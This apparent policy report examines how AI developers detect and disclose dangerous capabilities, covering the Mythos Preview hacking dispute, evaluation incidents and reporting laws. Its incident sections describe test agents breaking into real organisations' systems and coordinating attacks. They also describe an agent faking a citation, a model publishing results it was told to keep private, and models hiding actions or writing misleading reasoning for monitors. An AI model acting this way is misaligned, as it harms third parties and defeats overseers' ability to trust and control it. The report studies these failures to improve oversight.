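Attackers can also combine models. OpenAI could test GPT-5.2 thoroughly, and Google could do the same with Gemini, without either company learning what the two models can do together, so neither could warn governments about it.

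### The dispute over Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software and had written working attacks. It limited access to the model. Within two days, Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could already do much of the same analysis. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, a company with its own system for finding software flaws. If he was right, developers had underestimated models that were already public.

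Fort took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the function containing each one, and asked eight models to look for problems. All eight noticed a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only gpt-oss-120b fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. OpenAI had published that model's weights eight months earlier, after trying to estimate the worst that anybody could do with them.

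The main objection was that Fort had told the models where to look. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and he gave the models one function. Some prompts also hinted at what might be wrong. Fort lists both limitations and accepts that his tests do not show that open models could find and exploit the flaws on their own.

The models also raised false alarms. After a reader asked about this, Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 attempts. The same six had found the real flaw every time, but that result is weaker evidence of skill because they often reported a flaw in the repaired code too. If a scanner wrongly flagged even a tenth of 35,000 files, somebody would have to check 3,500 false alarms.

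Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing had helped. Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws in code, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the problem. Each model had eight attempts, and none gave a fully correct account of either flaw. When given only the right function, two of the five partly explained the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult even then.

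These failures set only a lower bound on what the models can do, and Fort's *System Over Model* soon reported better results from whole files. It describes a scanner that does not try to guess where the flaws are. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing on what the code does, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. GPT-5.4 had put the right FreeBSD function first in only two of Semgrep's eight attempts, but it found the flaw in all three attempts with Fort's scanner. The comparison is rough because the two companies marked the answers differently. Fort had also written the scanner's prompts for this general type of flaw, and he already knew what Mythos had found.

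Three small models took part in both of Fort's FreeBSD tests, and each attempted every version three times:

| Model | Function only: found the flaw | Function only: cleared the repaired code | Whole file with scanner: found the flaw | Whole file with scanner: cleared the repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

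With the scanner, gpt-oss-20b no longer raised false alarms on the repaired code, but the two weaker models now sometimes missed the real flaw. Three attempts are too few to estimate how often either result would occur in practice.

Fort then scanned the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. The scanner reported hundreds of possible flaws, and he examined the most promising 30 to 40 with the help of stronger AI tools. Some were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers had already confirmed some of his reports. The scans and tests cost less than \$100 in total. He does not say how many of the hundreds were false alarms. His results do not include the OpenBSD flaw.

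Other attempts to repeat the FreeBSD result have had mixed outcomes. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running Fort's scanner on about 50 files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, though a second run made that less clear. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* states more confidently that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 already had the abilities Anthropic described, but Vidoc too has a commercial interest in the subject. AISLE later said that it and Anthropic had each earned three FreeBSD security advisories in the same release cycle. This shows that AISLE's system as a whole can find real flaws, but not how much of that is due to its models and how much to its experts.

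Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, offers the best candidate for a missed ability to write working attacks rather than just spot flaws. Anthropic had reported that the model almost never succeeded at developing attacks by itself. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, an outside group had already used it to produce two working attacks on the FreeBSD flaw in about four hours. The group did this in late March, after FreeBSD had published and repaired the flaw.

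That account comes from a blog hostile to Anthropic. If accurate, it is close to the strongest kind of evidence that a developer missed an ability, but the two tasks were different. Anthropic's figure described the model working alone, while the outside group chose a flaw that was already public and may have guided the model. A model can succeed once on an easier target and still have a success rate near zero on harder ones.

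Fort makes a good case that cheap models could find some of the flaws that Anthropic presented as evidence of Mythos's skill. He has not shown that they could find the subtler flaw without hints, and he did not test whether small models could write working attacks. A model's ability also varies a lot between kinds of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* looked at a type of flaw that lets one user reach another's data, and ranked Mythos 15th out of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found. An open model did better, although Semgrep marked Mythos's answers by a different method. A developer could be right that its model is far ahead at one hacking task and still not know that an older, public model is good enough at another.

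### Who publishes, and what

People rarely publish blog posts about new scaffolds that failed to improve a model's performance. XBOW mentioned its disappointing results with o3 in a single clause of a post about its success with GPT-5. Suppose 100 teams each try to get better results from a model than its developer did, five succeed, and only those five publish. A reader of those five accounts might conclude that developers nearly always miss something, even though 95 of the 100 attempts failed.

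Commercial interests make this worse, because XBOW and AISLE benefit if the scaffold matters more than the model, while Anthropic benefits if the model matters more. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody can tell whether Anthropic's showcased findings are representative without knowing how many false alarms Mythos raised. The same is true of the hundreds of findings from Fort's scanner.

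Other successes never become public. A criminal who finds a better way to use a model, for example, has good reason to keep it secret. Outsiders also tend to work on tasks that they can easily access and check, which explains why the known cases are in mathematics, puzzles and common software. Few people could show that a model is unexpectedly good at attacking a power station's control system, and almost nobody could safely or legally show that one is unexpectedly good at helping to make a biological weapon. The lack of published cases in those areas is therefore weak evidence that developers have missed nothing there.

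Published cases show that outsiders sometimes get a model to do more than its developer reported, but they cannot show how often this happens. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to choose the models and tasks before seeing any results, give every team the same time and money, and publish the failures along with the successes.

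## What developers' own records show

System cards and incident reports are the best evidence of what a developer knew about a model and when, because they contain dates, test settings and admissions of error that nobody outside the company could supply. But developers write these documents themselves and care how the documents make them look.

### How Anthropic found the hacking ability of Mythos Preview

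Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer finding a dangerous ability and warning others about it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company saw signs during training that the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using the model on 24 February. Anthropic found the model's hacking ability in its own tests and announced it on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. It gave access only to organisations that would use the model to secure important software.

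The testers were most worried that the model could do more than find flaws. It could also turn a flaw into a usable piece of an attack and join several pieces into a complete one, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026).

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company had not trained the model on security tasks at all. This case counts in the developers' favour, because a company should be most likely to miss an ability it never trained for.

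The hacking ability was easier to catch because hacking is close to programming, which Anthropic tests constantly, and because an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had shown a hint of it. That model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made this task a regular test, and Mythos Preview did far better on it. Developers might have neither advantage when trying to detect an ability in biology.

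### When governments heard

It is harder to establish when Anthropic told governments. Its announcement mentions only "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) cites an unnamed Anthropic official as saying that the company had briefed senior officials before any external release. Those briefed included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The company's account in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* differs slightly, placing the briefing before the launch of Project Glasswing.

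The difference could be several weeks. Many of Anthropic's partners had already been using the model for that long by 7 April, so a briefing before any outside access must have happened in March or earlier, while a briefing before the launch could have happened as late as 6 April. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that, according to Axios, Anthropic had already warned top officials privately. The US government therefore almost certainly heard before the public did, but the only evidence for the earlier date is the company's own statement.

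Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, to examine for risks involving hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so governments did not have to take the description of the model on trust.

### How well the warning held up

AISI's tests confirmed that the model was more capable than earlier ones. Two years before, the best models could barely do beginner-level hacking tasks.

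Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the findings in June. Senator Mark Warner had already told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of the classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency, and the agency declined to comment. Without knowing what access the testers gave the model, we can't tell how well an outside attacker would have done.

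In a later update, Anthropic reported using Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the model's own estimate, it found 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them serious. Someone has to check each reported flaw.

Sceptics mostly doubt that Mythos was special. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

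The ability could be real even if both objections are correct. If the sceptics are right, attackers could get similar help from models that nobody had restricted, and Anthropic's warning was accurate about the ability but late. Fort made much the same argument about small, cheap models, but he showed it for only part of the work.

### What Anthropic admits it may have missed

In the same system card, Anthropic says that late in testing it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. It was not confident it had found them all. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day, acknowledges errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The company did not think these errors made Mythos Preview significantly more dangerous, but it said this standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

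Anthropic found that it had marked some correct answers as wrong on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, so its new scores may not match those it published earlier.

In the Firefox test, each model had five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser. In each attempt, the model started from that group and chose which flaw to turn into a working attack. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two and repeated the test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than before. From a few transcripts, the testers suspect that Sonnet had also identified the two flaws as the most promising, but could not exploit them and wasted its attempts on them. Once they were gone, it looked further and found others that it could exploit. Anyone who had run only the first version of the test would have underestimated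 Sonnet.

Anthropic ran its hacking tests with the model's built-in reasoning turned off, though the model had a separate tool for thinking between steps. The model may therefore be able to score higher than the published results.

Time and token limits also restricted what outside testers could measure. In one research task, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main ideas in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it had too little time to run many experiments. In the hacking tests, its results were still improving when it reached the token limit. Anthropic rightly calls both sets of results lower bounds. But it also argues that the model's failure to complete one simulated industrial network within the token limit puts a bound on how much it had improved. That doesn't follow, because the token limit may have caused the failure.

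Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are also now too easy for Mythos Preview, which solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges it attempted, on all ten tries at each. The company therefore relies more on trends and on what its staff say.

To judge whether AI was speeding up its own development, Anthropic compared the recent rate of improvement in its models with the earlier rate. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the company divided the two periods. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to human research. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet compress two years of progress into one, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

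Staff can also overestimate a model. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. A developer that reported every such claim to governments before checking it would pass on many mistakes.

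OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs. The framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so OpenAI does not claim that failing a test proves a model harmless.

However, a caveat that applies to every model doesn't help a government decide which one to worry about. The remark that Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit is more useful because it concerns a particular model and suggests what to test next.

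### What "cannot rule out" means

If failed tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, a developer still has to decide how to treat a model that might be dangerous. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed the threshold when it could not rule that out.

As a precaution, OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" capability level to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use other tools, for biology in July 2025, and to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, for hacking in February 2026. Only six months before the second decision, OpenAI's tests had put GPT-5 below that level for hacking.

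On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, had hacking abilities at "Critical", the top level of its framework. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that the company slowed its work on Astra after finding large advances in programming and hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, less than seven months after OpenAI's first precautionary High rating for hacking.

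Anthropic uses similar reasoning in biology and chemistry. It finds it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, so it gives the model strong safeguards without waiting to settle the question.

Such a statement gives a warning without knowledge of the capability. The developer is reporting that its tests no longer provide enough reassurance, which it can know even when it doesn't know what the model can do. Whether it should take precautions depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the capability, $K$ the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and $L$ the loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when

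$$pL>(1-p)K,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{K}{K+L}$$

If the loss would be 49 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should act whenever the probability of the loss is above 2%. If it acted on many models just above that line, about 49 out of 50 of its warnings would be false alarms, but it would still have been right to give them.

These warnings also make a developer's silence more informative. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models had a dangerous capability, and a model had a 5.7% chance of being dangerous if its developer reported nothing. Suppose that developers also warn the government when they cannot rule the capability out, so that they give some kind of warning about 90 of the dangerous models and 270 of the harmless ones. A model with a warning then has a 25% chance of being dangerous, and a model without one has a chance of 10 in 640, or about 1.6%. The numbers are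 invented to illustrate the tradeoff, which here is a lower risk among models without warnings in return for three false alarms per genuine one.

The exchange works only if developers are selective. If they say of every new model that they cannot rule out the danger, the chance that a model with a warning is dangerous goes back to 10%, which the government already knew.

False alarms also do practical harm. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, and the company complied by disabling them for all customers. Security experts wrote to the government to object that this took away the best tools for defence "without a good reason", the Associated Press reported. The order followed a security concern that the government itself had raised, not a developer's "cannot rule out" statement. But any restriction on a model that is good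 at finding flaws also affects the people who repair them. By October, Anthropic had set up three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer restrictions for those who qualify.

It can be very hard to tell afterwards whether a precaution was necessary. If nobody makes a weapon with a restricted model, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been capable of helping. OpenAI was satisfied within a month that it had answered this question for Astra, but a precautionary rating in biology might stay in place for years without anybody learning whether it was right.

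OpenAI could give these warnings about hacking and biological weapons because its framework lists both. The government gets no such warning about an ability that no developer has listed.

### Actions that nobody noticed

Developers can also be unaware of what their models have already done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while they were supposed to be taking a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

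OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An incident involving OpenAI's models and the Australian government's Medicare portal became known later.

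| Incident | When it happened | How the developer found out | When a government knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Traced it to its own agents on 20 July, after the victim had disclosed it | By 21 July, when OpenAI announced it publicly |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Knew by August | 10 September, when the Australian government was told |
| Three breaches (Anthropic) | The earliest in April | Reviewed its test records on 23–24 July | By 30 July, when Anthropic published its account |

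For the first and third incidents, the last column gives the latest date on which a government could have learned of the incident from the news. Either company may have told officials earlier. In its account, Anthropic mentions contacting the three organisations and its testing partner, Irregular, but no government agency. Neither company answered when The Record, a security news site, asked whether law enforcement had been in touch.

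Nearly all of the delay in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases came from the developers not knowing what had happened. Anthropic was unaware of the earliest of its three breaches for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Once it had found all three, it took three days to start notifying the organisations and six to tell the public. OpenAI was unaware of its part in the Hugging Face attack until about a week after the attack ended, and announced it the day after finding out.

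In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not know about the incident for at least six weeks. After it found out, between ten days and almost six weeks passed before the Australian government heard about it. OpenAI had control over the second delay, but honesty could not have shortened the first.

An earlier incident looks more like simple delay. An unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* estimates that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later. The company must have known for part of that time, because by then it had already withdrawn the model, improved the safeguards and put it back into internal use. It also publicly celebrated the model's success in mathematics before disclosing the incident.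 OpenAI has since said that it publishes such reports less often than it would like, and has adopted a new procedure to speed them up.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the breaches. Perhaps nobody would have known about them if Anthropic hadn't looked, so the number of published incidents is a minimum. Anthropic's July review also covered only one kind of event in one kind of test.

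### An unnoticed action is not an unknown capability

These incidents do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic had underestimated what its models could do. Anthropic was running the tests to measure hacking ability, and already knew its models had plenty. In the three breaches, the models used only basic techniques and did not find or exploit any complex flaw. Anthropic did not know that its models had attacked real organisations, but it would not have been surprised to learn that they could.

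Engadget reported that an OpenAI agent was asked to name large lakes and cite a web page as its source. It found the right answers but could not provide the citation, so it uploaded its answers to a web page and cited that page. Any developer would know that an agent with internet access can upload a page, but it would be harder to predict that this one would do so to get around a request for a source.

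The incidents therefore can't be counted as missed capabilities, however serious they were. They do show that a developer can have evidence in its files for months without anybody reading it. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed involved a breach. If its staff had picked 1,000 runs at random and read every one, the chance of finding at least one of the six would have been

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1{,}000}{141{,}006}\right)^6\approx 4\%$$

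With 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing even one case would still have been only about 36%. Testers could also miss a rare success at a dangerous task, especially if they look only at average scores. A model that succeeds six times in 141,006 attempts has a success rate of about 0.004%, which a summary would round to zero.

An unexpected action may also reveal an ability that tests missed. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used an internal software repository as a message board and shared ways of breaking into systems. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Testing one agent at a time would not show what hundreds can do together. It is not clear whether OpenAI had foreseen this, but the cooperation seems much more likely than the break-in to be an ability that tests missed.

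Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while using Mythos Preview internally, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. When an obstacle stopped it, the model occasionally took reckless steps to finish its task, and in rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. The 24-hour review had not prepared the company for this. Anthropic says it did not know the level of risk when it first let staff use the model, partly because its automated tests could not imitate long sessions on networked computers.

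The earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, but they could do more damage when they misbehaved because they were more capable and staff trusted them with more. Anthropic knew that the model was very capable and had tested how often it misbehaved, but still underestimated what its capability and misbehavior could together lead to in ordinary work. It learned this from its employees' use of the model, before any general release.

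That source of knowledge is becoming more important as companies hold back their strongest models. In late November 2026, Mills reported a debate within Anthropic, OpenAI and the wider research community over whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. If companies did this, customers and rivals could not find what the developer had missed.

The developer's own records may also become harder to interpret. In its July review, Anthropic could often tell whether a model believed it was attacking a real system, because the model had written down its reasoning. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning completely or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A reviewer could still see which systems such a model had entered, but would find it much harder to tell whether a failed attempt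 was the model's best.

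## What reporting rules can and cannot do about missing knowledge

A government can order a developer to hand over its records, but it will learn little from the records of a weak test. Reporting rules can impose a knowledge-based duty, which requires a developer to report what it has found, or a search-based duty, which also requires it to look for specified abilities with a specified amount of effort. A landlord with a knowledge-based duty to report gas leaks can comply without ever looking at the boiler, but if he must have it inspected every year, he will learn about some leaks.

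On its own, a knowledge-based duty can make testing less attractive. Suppose that a test costs $c$ and has a probability $q$ of finding a dangerous ability, and that reporting the ability would cost the developer $D$ in delays and extra safeguards. Let $B$ be what the result is worth to the company, for instance because it avoids a scandal after launch. Let $F$ be the fine for not testing, and $a$ the chance that an inspector notices. Testing then pays when

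$$B+aF>c+qD$$

Under a purely knowledge-based rule, $F$ is zero. If the test costs \$1 million and has a 10% chance of leading to a delay that costs \$50 million, the right-hand side is \$6 million. A company that values the result at \$2 million would skip the test unless the expected fine was above \$4 million. These numbers are invented. Developers do test a great deal, so they must value the results more than this or care about the harm. But a company in a close race could save money by not testing, and a knowledge-based rule would not stop it.

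### What the laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was mostly knowledge-based. According to the law firm Brownstein's summary, section 4.2 required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. The order listed dangers such as hacking and biological weapons but set no concrete tests or thresholds, so a company could comply by reporting the results of poor tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

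California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the most advanced developers must publish a safety framework and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. This partly obliges them to investigate their models, but each developer writes its own framework and so largely decides how thoroughly to investigate. The law also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely reported the results of a weak test could rely on that exception, unless a court found it unreasonable to trust such a test.

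California's fines also depend on the developer's own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to \$1 million each time it violates its framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies, and all twelve got between 0 and 10% for their processes for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA mentions testing for emerging ones, but no company describes a deliberate search for them. California can't hold a developer to such a search if its framework doesn't promise one.

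These scores measure only what the companies wrote down, so a company may do more or less searching than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a short system card), although it had committed to sharing test results.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, so their duty to look for problems depends heavily on what they write in it. They will also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. The weeks in 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI did not know about their own models' break-ins would therefore not have counted toward the deadline.

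The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a full duty to search. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that sign must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what people misusing the model could achieve, and do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They must also run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, and update their report if, for example, better testing methods undermine the old results. For their most capable models, they must normally update the report at least every six months.

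Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the Act itself requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Still, a developer that uses the best methods known in March complies even if somebody publishes much better ones in April.

The US order that President Trump signed in June 2026 imposes neither kind of duty. Developers may choose to give the government access to their strongest models before release, and NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* adds that the government will build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. So the government can now do some of its own examination of models, if companies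 allow it.

### Where each remedy helps

The main proposals for improving matters repair different links in the chain that leads to a warning:

| Remedy | Gets somebody to look for the ability | Helps to bring it out | Gets the result to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that state methods, budgets and uncertainty | Only by showing what nobody tested | Only by showing how weak the test was | Yes |
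| Safety margins | No | No, but allows for a limited miss | No, unless the rule includes a report |
| Repeat tests after release | Only if testers add new tasks | Yes, as methods improve | Only if the developer must report again |
| Government testing | Yes, in areas that the government chooses | Partly | Yes |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Yes, if they can choose what to test | Yes, with the company's own tools | Depends on whom they report to |
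| Channels for outside finders | Yes, mostly after release | Yes, for those who have the skill and access | Yes |

### Reporting how the test went

Suppose one developer reports that its model cannot break into a certain kind of control system. Another reports that its model failed 300 times with no debugger, no fine-tuning, and a limit of 2 million tokens, and that it was still making progress when the tokens ran out. The second report is much more useful to an official, because she can ask for a test with a debugger or a higher token limit, and she knows not to treat the failure as an upper bound on what the model can do.

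This kind of report takes the developer very little effort, because it already has the information. Yet most published test set-ups in AISI's survey left out even the token limit. A useful report would also list the dangerous abilities that nobody tested for, since officials cannot otherwise tell a failed test from one that was never run.

Uncertainty is harder to report usefully, because a developer can attach the same cautious sentence to every model. Officials could instead ask for a number, such as the chance that a competent outside team will get the model past a danger threshold within six months, and later compare the forecasts with what happened. If a company put the chance at 5% for each of ten models, and those forecasts were accurate and the cases independent, outsiders would succeed with three or more models only about 1% of the time. Such a result would therefore suggest that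 the company was overconfident. Collecting enough results from any one company would take years, and the method works only if outsiders seriously try.

Trade secrets can also limit what officials learn. Under the 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure, which would send reports through a central office, developers would give a full account of their tests and the scale of the testing effort, but leave out their fine-tuning techniques, which a competitor or spy might want. It is reasonable for a company to withhold the techniques it uses in training. But if it also withheld the fine-tuning it used in tests, officials would lose information they need, because fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities best in the password experiments.

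### Acting before the dangerous level

A developer that expects its tests to miss something can introduce safeguards before a model reaches the level it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and crossed the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. A model could therefore trigger the safeguards with an average success rate of only 5%.

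The difficulty is deciding how large the margin should be. If better elicitation could multiply the measured ability by $g$, and $d$ is the dangerous level, the developer should act once the measured level $m$ reaches

$$m\ge\frac{d}{g}$$

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can reliably do hacking tasks that take a human expert 14 hours. AISI's results were about seven times higher with its larger token budget than with its smaller one, so a developer that tested with the smaller budget should introduce safeguards when its measured result reaches 2 hours. If it expected elicitation only to double the result, as METR thought possible for one coding model, it could wait until 7 hours. At the earlier pace of progress, a sevenfold margin introduces the safeguards about 13 months early, and during that time they may restrict models unnecessarily.

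Even a sevenfold margin can be too small. A better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a benchmark of memory flaws from 5% to 71%. If 70% had been the dangerous level, a sevenfold margin would have triggered safeguards at 10%, and the original score of 5% would not have reached that. A margin also doesn't help when a model scores zero because it answered in the wrong format, or when nobody has written a test.

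Developers should therefore revise the margin as elicitation improves and its cost falls. Few have committed to tracking these changes. Ten of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 10% or less for tracking risk factors outside the model, which include the falling cost of elicitation. Developers can also drop the threshold itself. xAI's draft framework set specific capability levels, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's levels in hacking tests.

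Davidson and colleagues argue that a developer needs a smaller margin if it monitors how people use the model and can restrict features or cut off access when it sees a dangerous improvement. A company that publishes the model's weights can do neither, so it needs a larger margin before release.

### Testing again after release

According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40% over a basic scaffold. Historically, even the newest model with a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. The difference has since shrunk, but AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds matter less, the tasks have become too easy, or scaffold builders need time to catch up.

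This is a good reason to retest old models both on fixed dates and when a new method appears. If new methods appear at random and the developer retests every six months, it will try a new method three months late on average. By comparison, XBOW needed eight days to get its striking results from GPT-5. Requiring a test whenever somebody publishes a large improvement would get a faster response, but officials would have to decide which improvements count, and the rule would miss those that attackers don't publish.

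Repeating the same artificial test won't show everything that happens in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an evaluation gap, in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. A model may do very well on exam questions but badly in a messy office. It may also be more capable in practice than in tests if a company gives it tools and files that add to its abilities.

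Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, made a similar criticism at a briefing in September. Judging from that summer's incidents, he said, the tests that developers publish before release may not have represented how their models were used. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) also reports Chan's view that models inside the companies have not necessarily been through much safety testing. A test before release comes too late for such models. SB 53 also covers internal use, but again mainly through the framework that the developer writes.

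Records of real use can fill part of this gap. A developer could search its logs for successes at tasks that the model had failed in tests, and then test those abilities properly. The search would have to cover millions of conversations without exposing customers' private business, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on the records of the Hugging Face attack "super, super unreliable".

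### Testers from outside and inside

Government testers can look for dangers that a company doesn't know about or would prefer not to examine. A weapons laboratory has secret knowledge of which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and can test whether a model helps with them. A company usually lacks that knowledge and may not be allowed to have it. A government that runs its own tests also doesn't have to wait for the company to report results.

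The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems, some of them before release, but says it may underestimate the most that models can do, particularly when an attacker uses them. This is because it often cannot fine-tune the models, does not use the largest possible token budgets, and does not always build a scaffold for the task. An official who hears that the institute found nothing should therefore still ask how the models were tested.

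In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers. The June order gives federal testers at most a month before release. The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that industry leaders reportedly wanted 14. A month is enough for the kind of work XBOW did, but probably not for discovering a new way of prompting. The review period also depends on a release date, so it helps little with a model that the company keeps for itself.

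Evaluators embedded in a company could avoid several of these problems. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could use the developer's best scaffolds, fine-tune the model and examine versions the public never sees. They could also notice if the company dropped a planned test without saying so.

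Much depends on the terms. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to contact officials may find the ability but be unable to warn them. One who spends years with the same colleagues may come to share their idea of what is worth testing. Both companies made a pledge, which they can change. Under the firmer 2024 proposal, the government would place its own auditors in each leading company to oversee the tests and see the results. That might require an agency with regulatory powers, since the institute that houses the US testing centre is not a regulator.

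### A central office for warnings

People outside these companies also find dangerous abilities, and they may not know whom to tell. The 2024 proposal would give them an office to contact. The idea comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing.

The drafters interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, research and civil society. Companies worried that officials would leak their trade secrets, and employees had signed nondisclosure agreements. A researcher who got a model to work out nuclear secrets might commit a crime by possessing the answer. The drafters also found that no American office had the job of collecting such reports and passing them on, and that for some dangers no agency was clearly responsible.

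Their system has three groups of participants:

- **Finders** are the people who discover the ability. They may work for the developer, for a testing company that it has hired, or for a government, or they may be independent researchers.
- **The coordinator** is an office, preferably in the federal government, that receives reports through secure and legally protected channels, sorts them and sends them to the right people.
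- **Defenders** are those who can reduce the harm, including government agencies, the AI companies themselves, and businesses such as makers of synthetic DNA.

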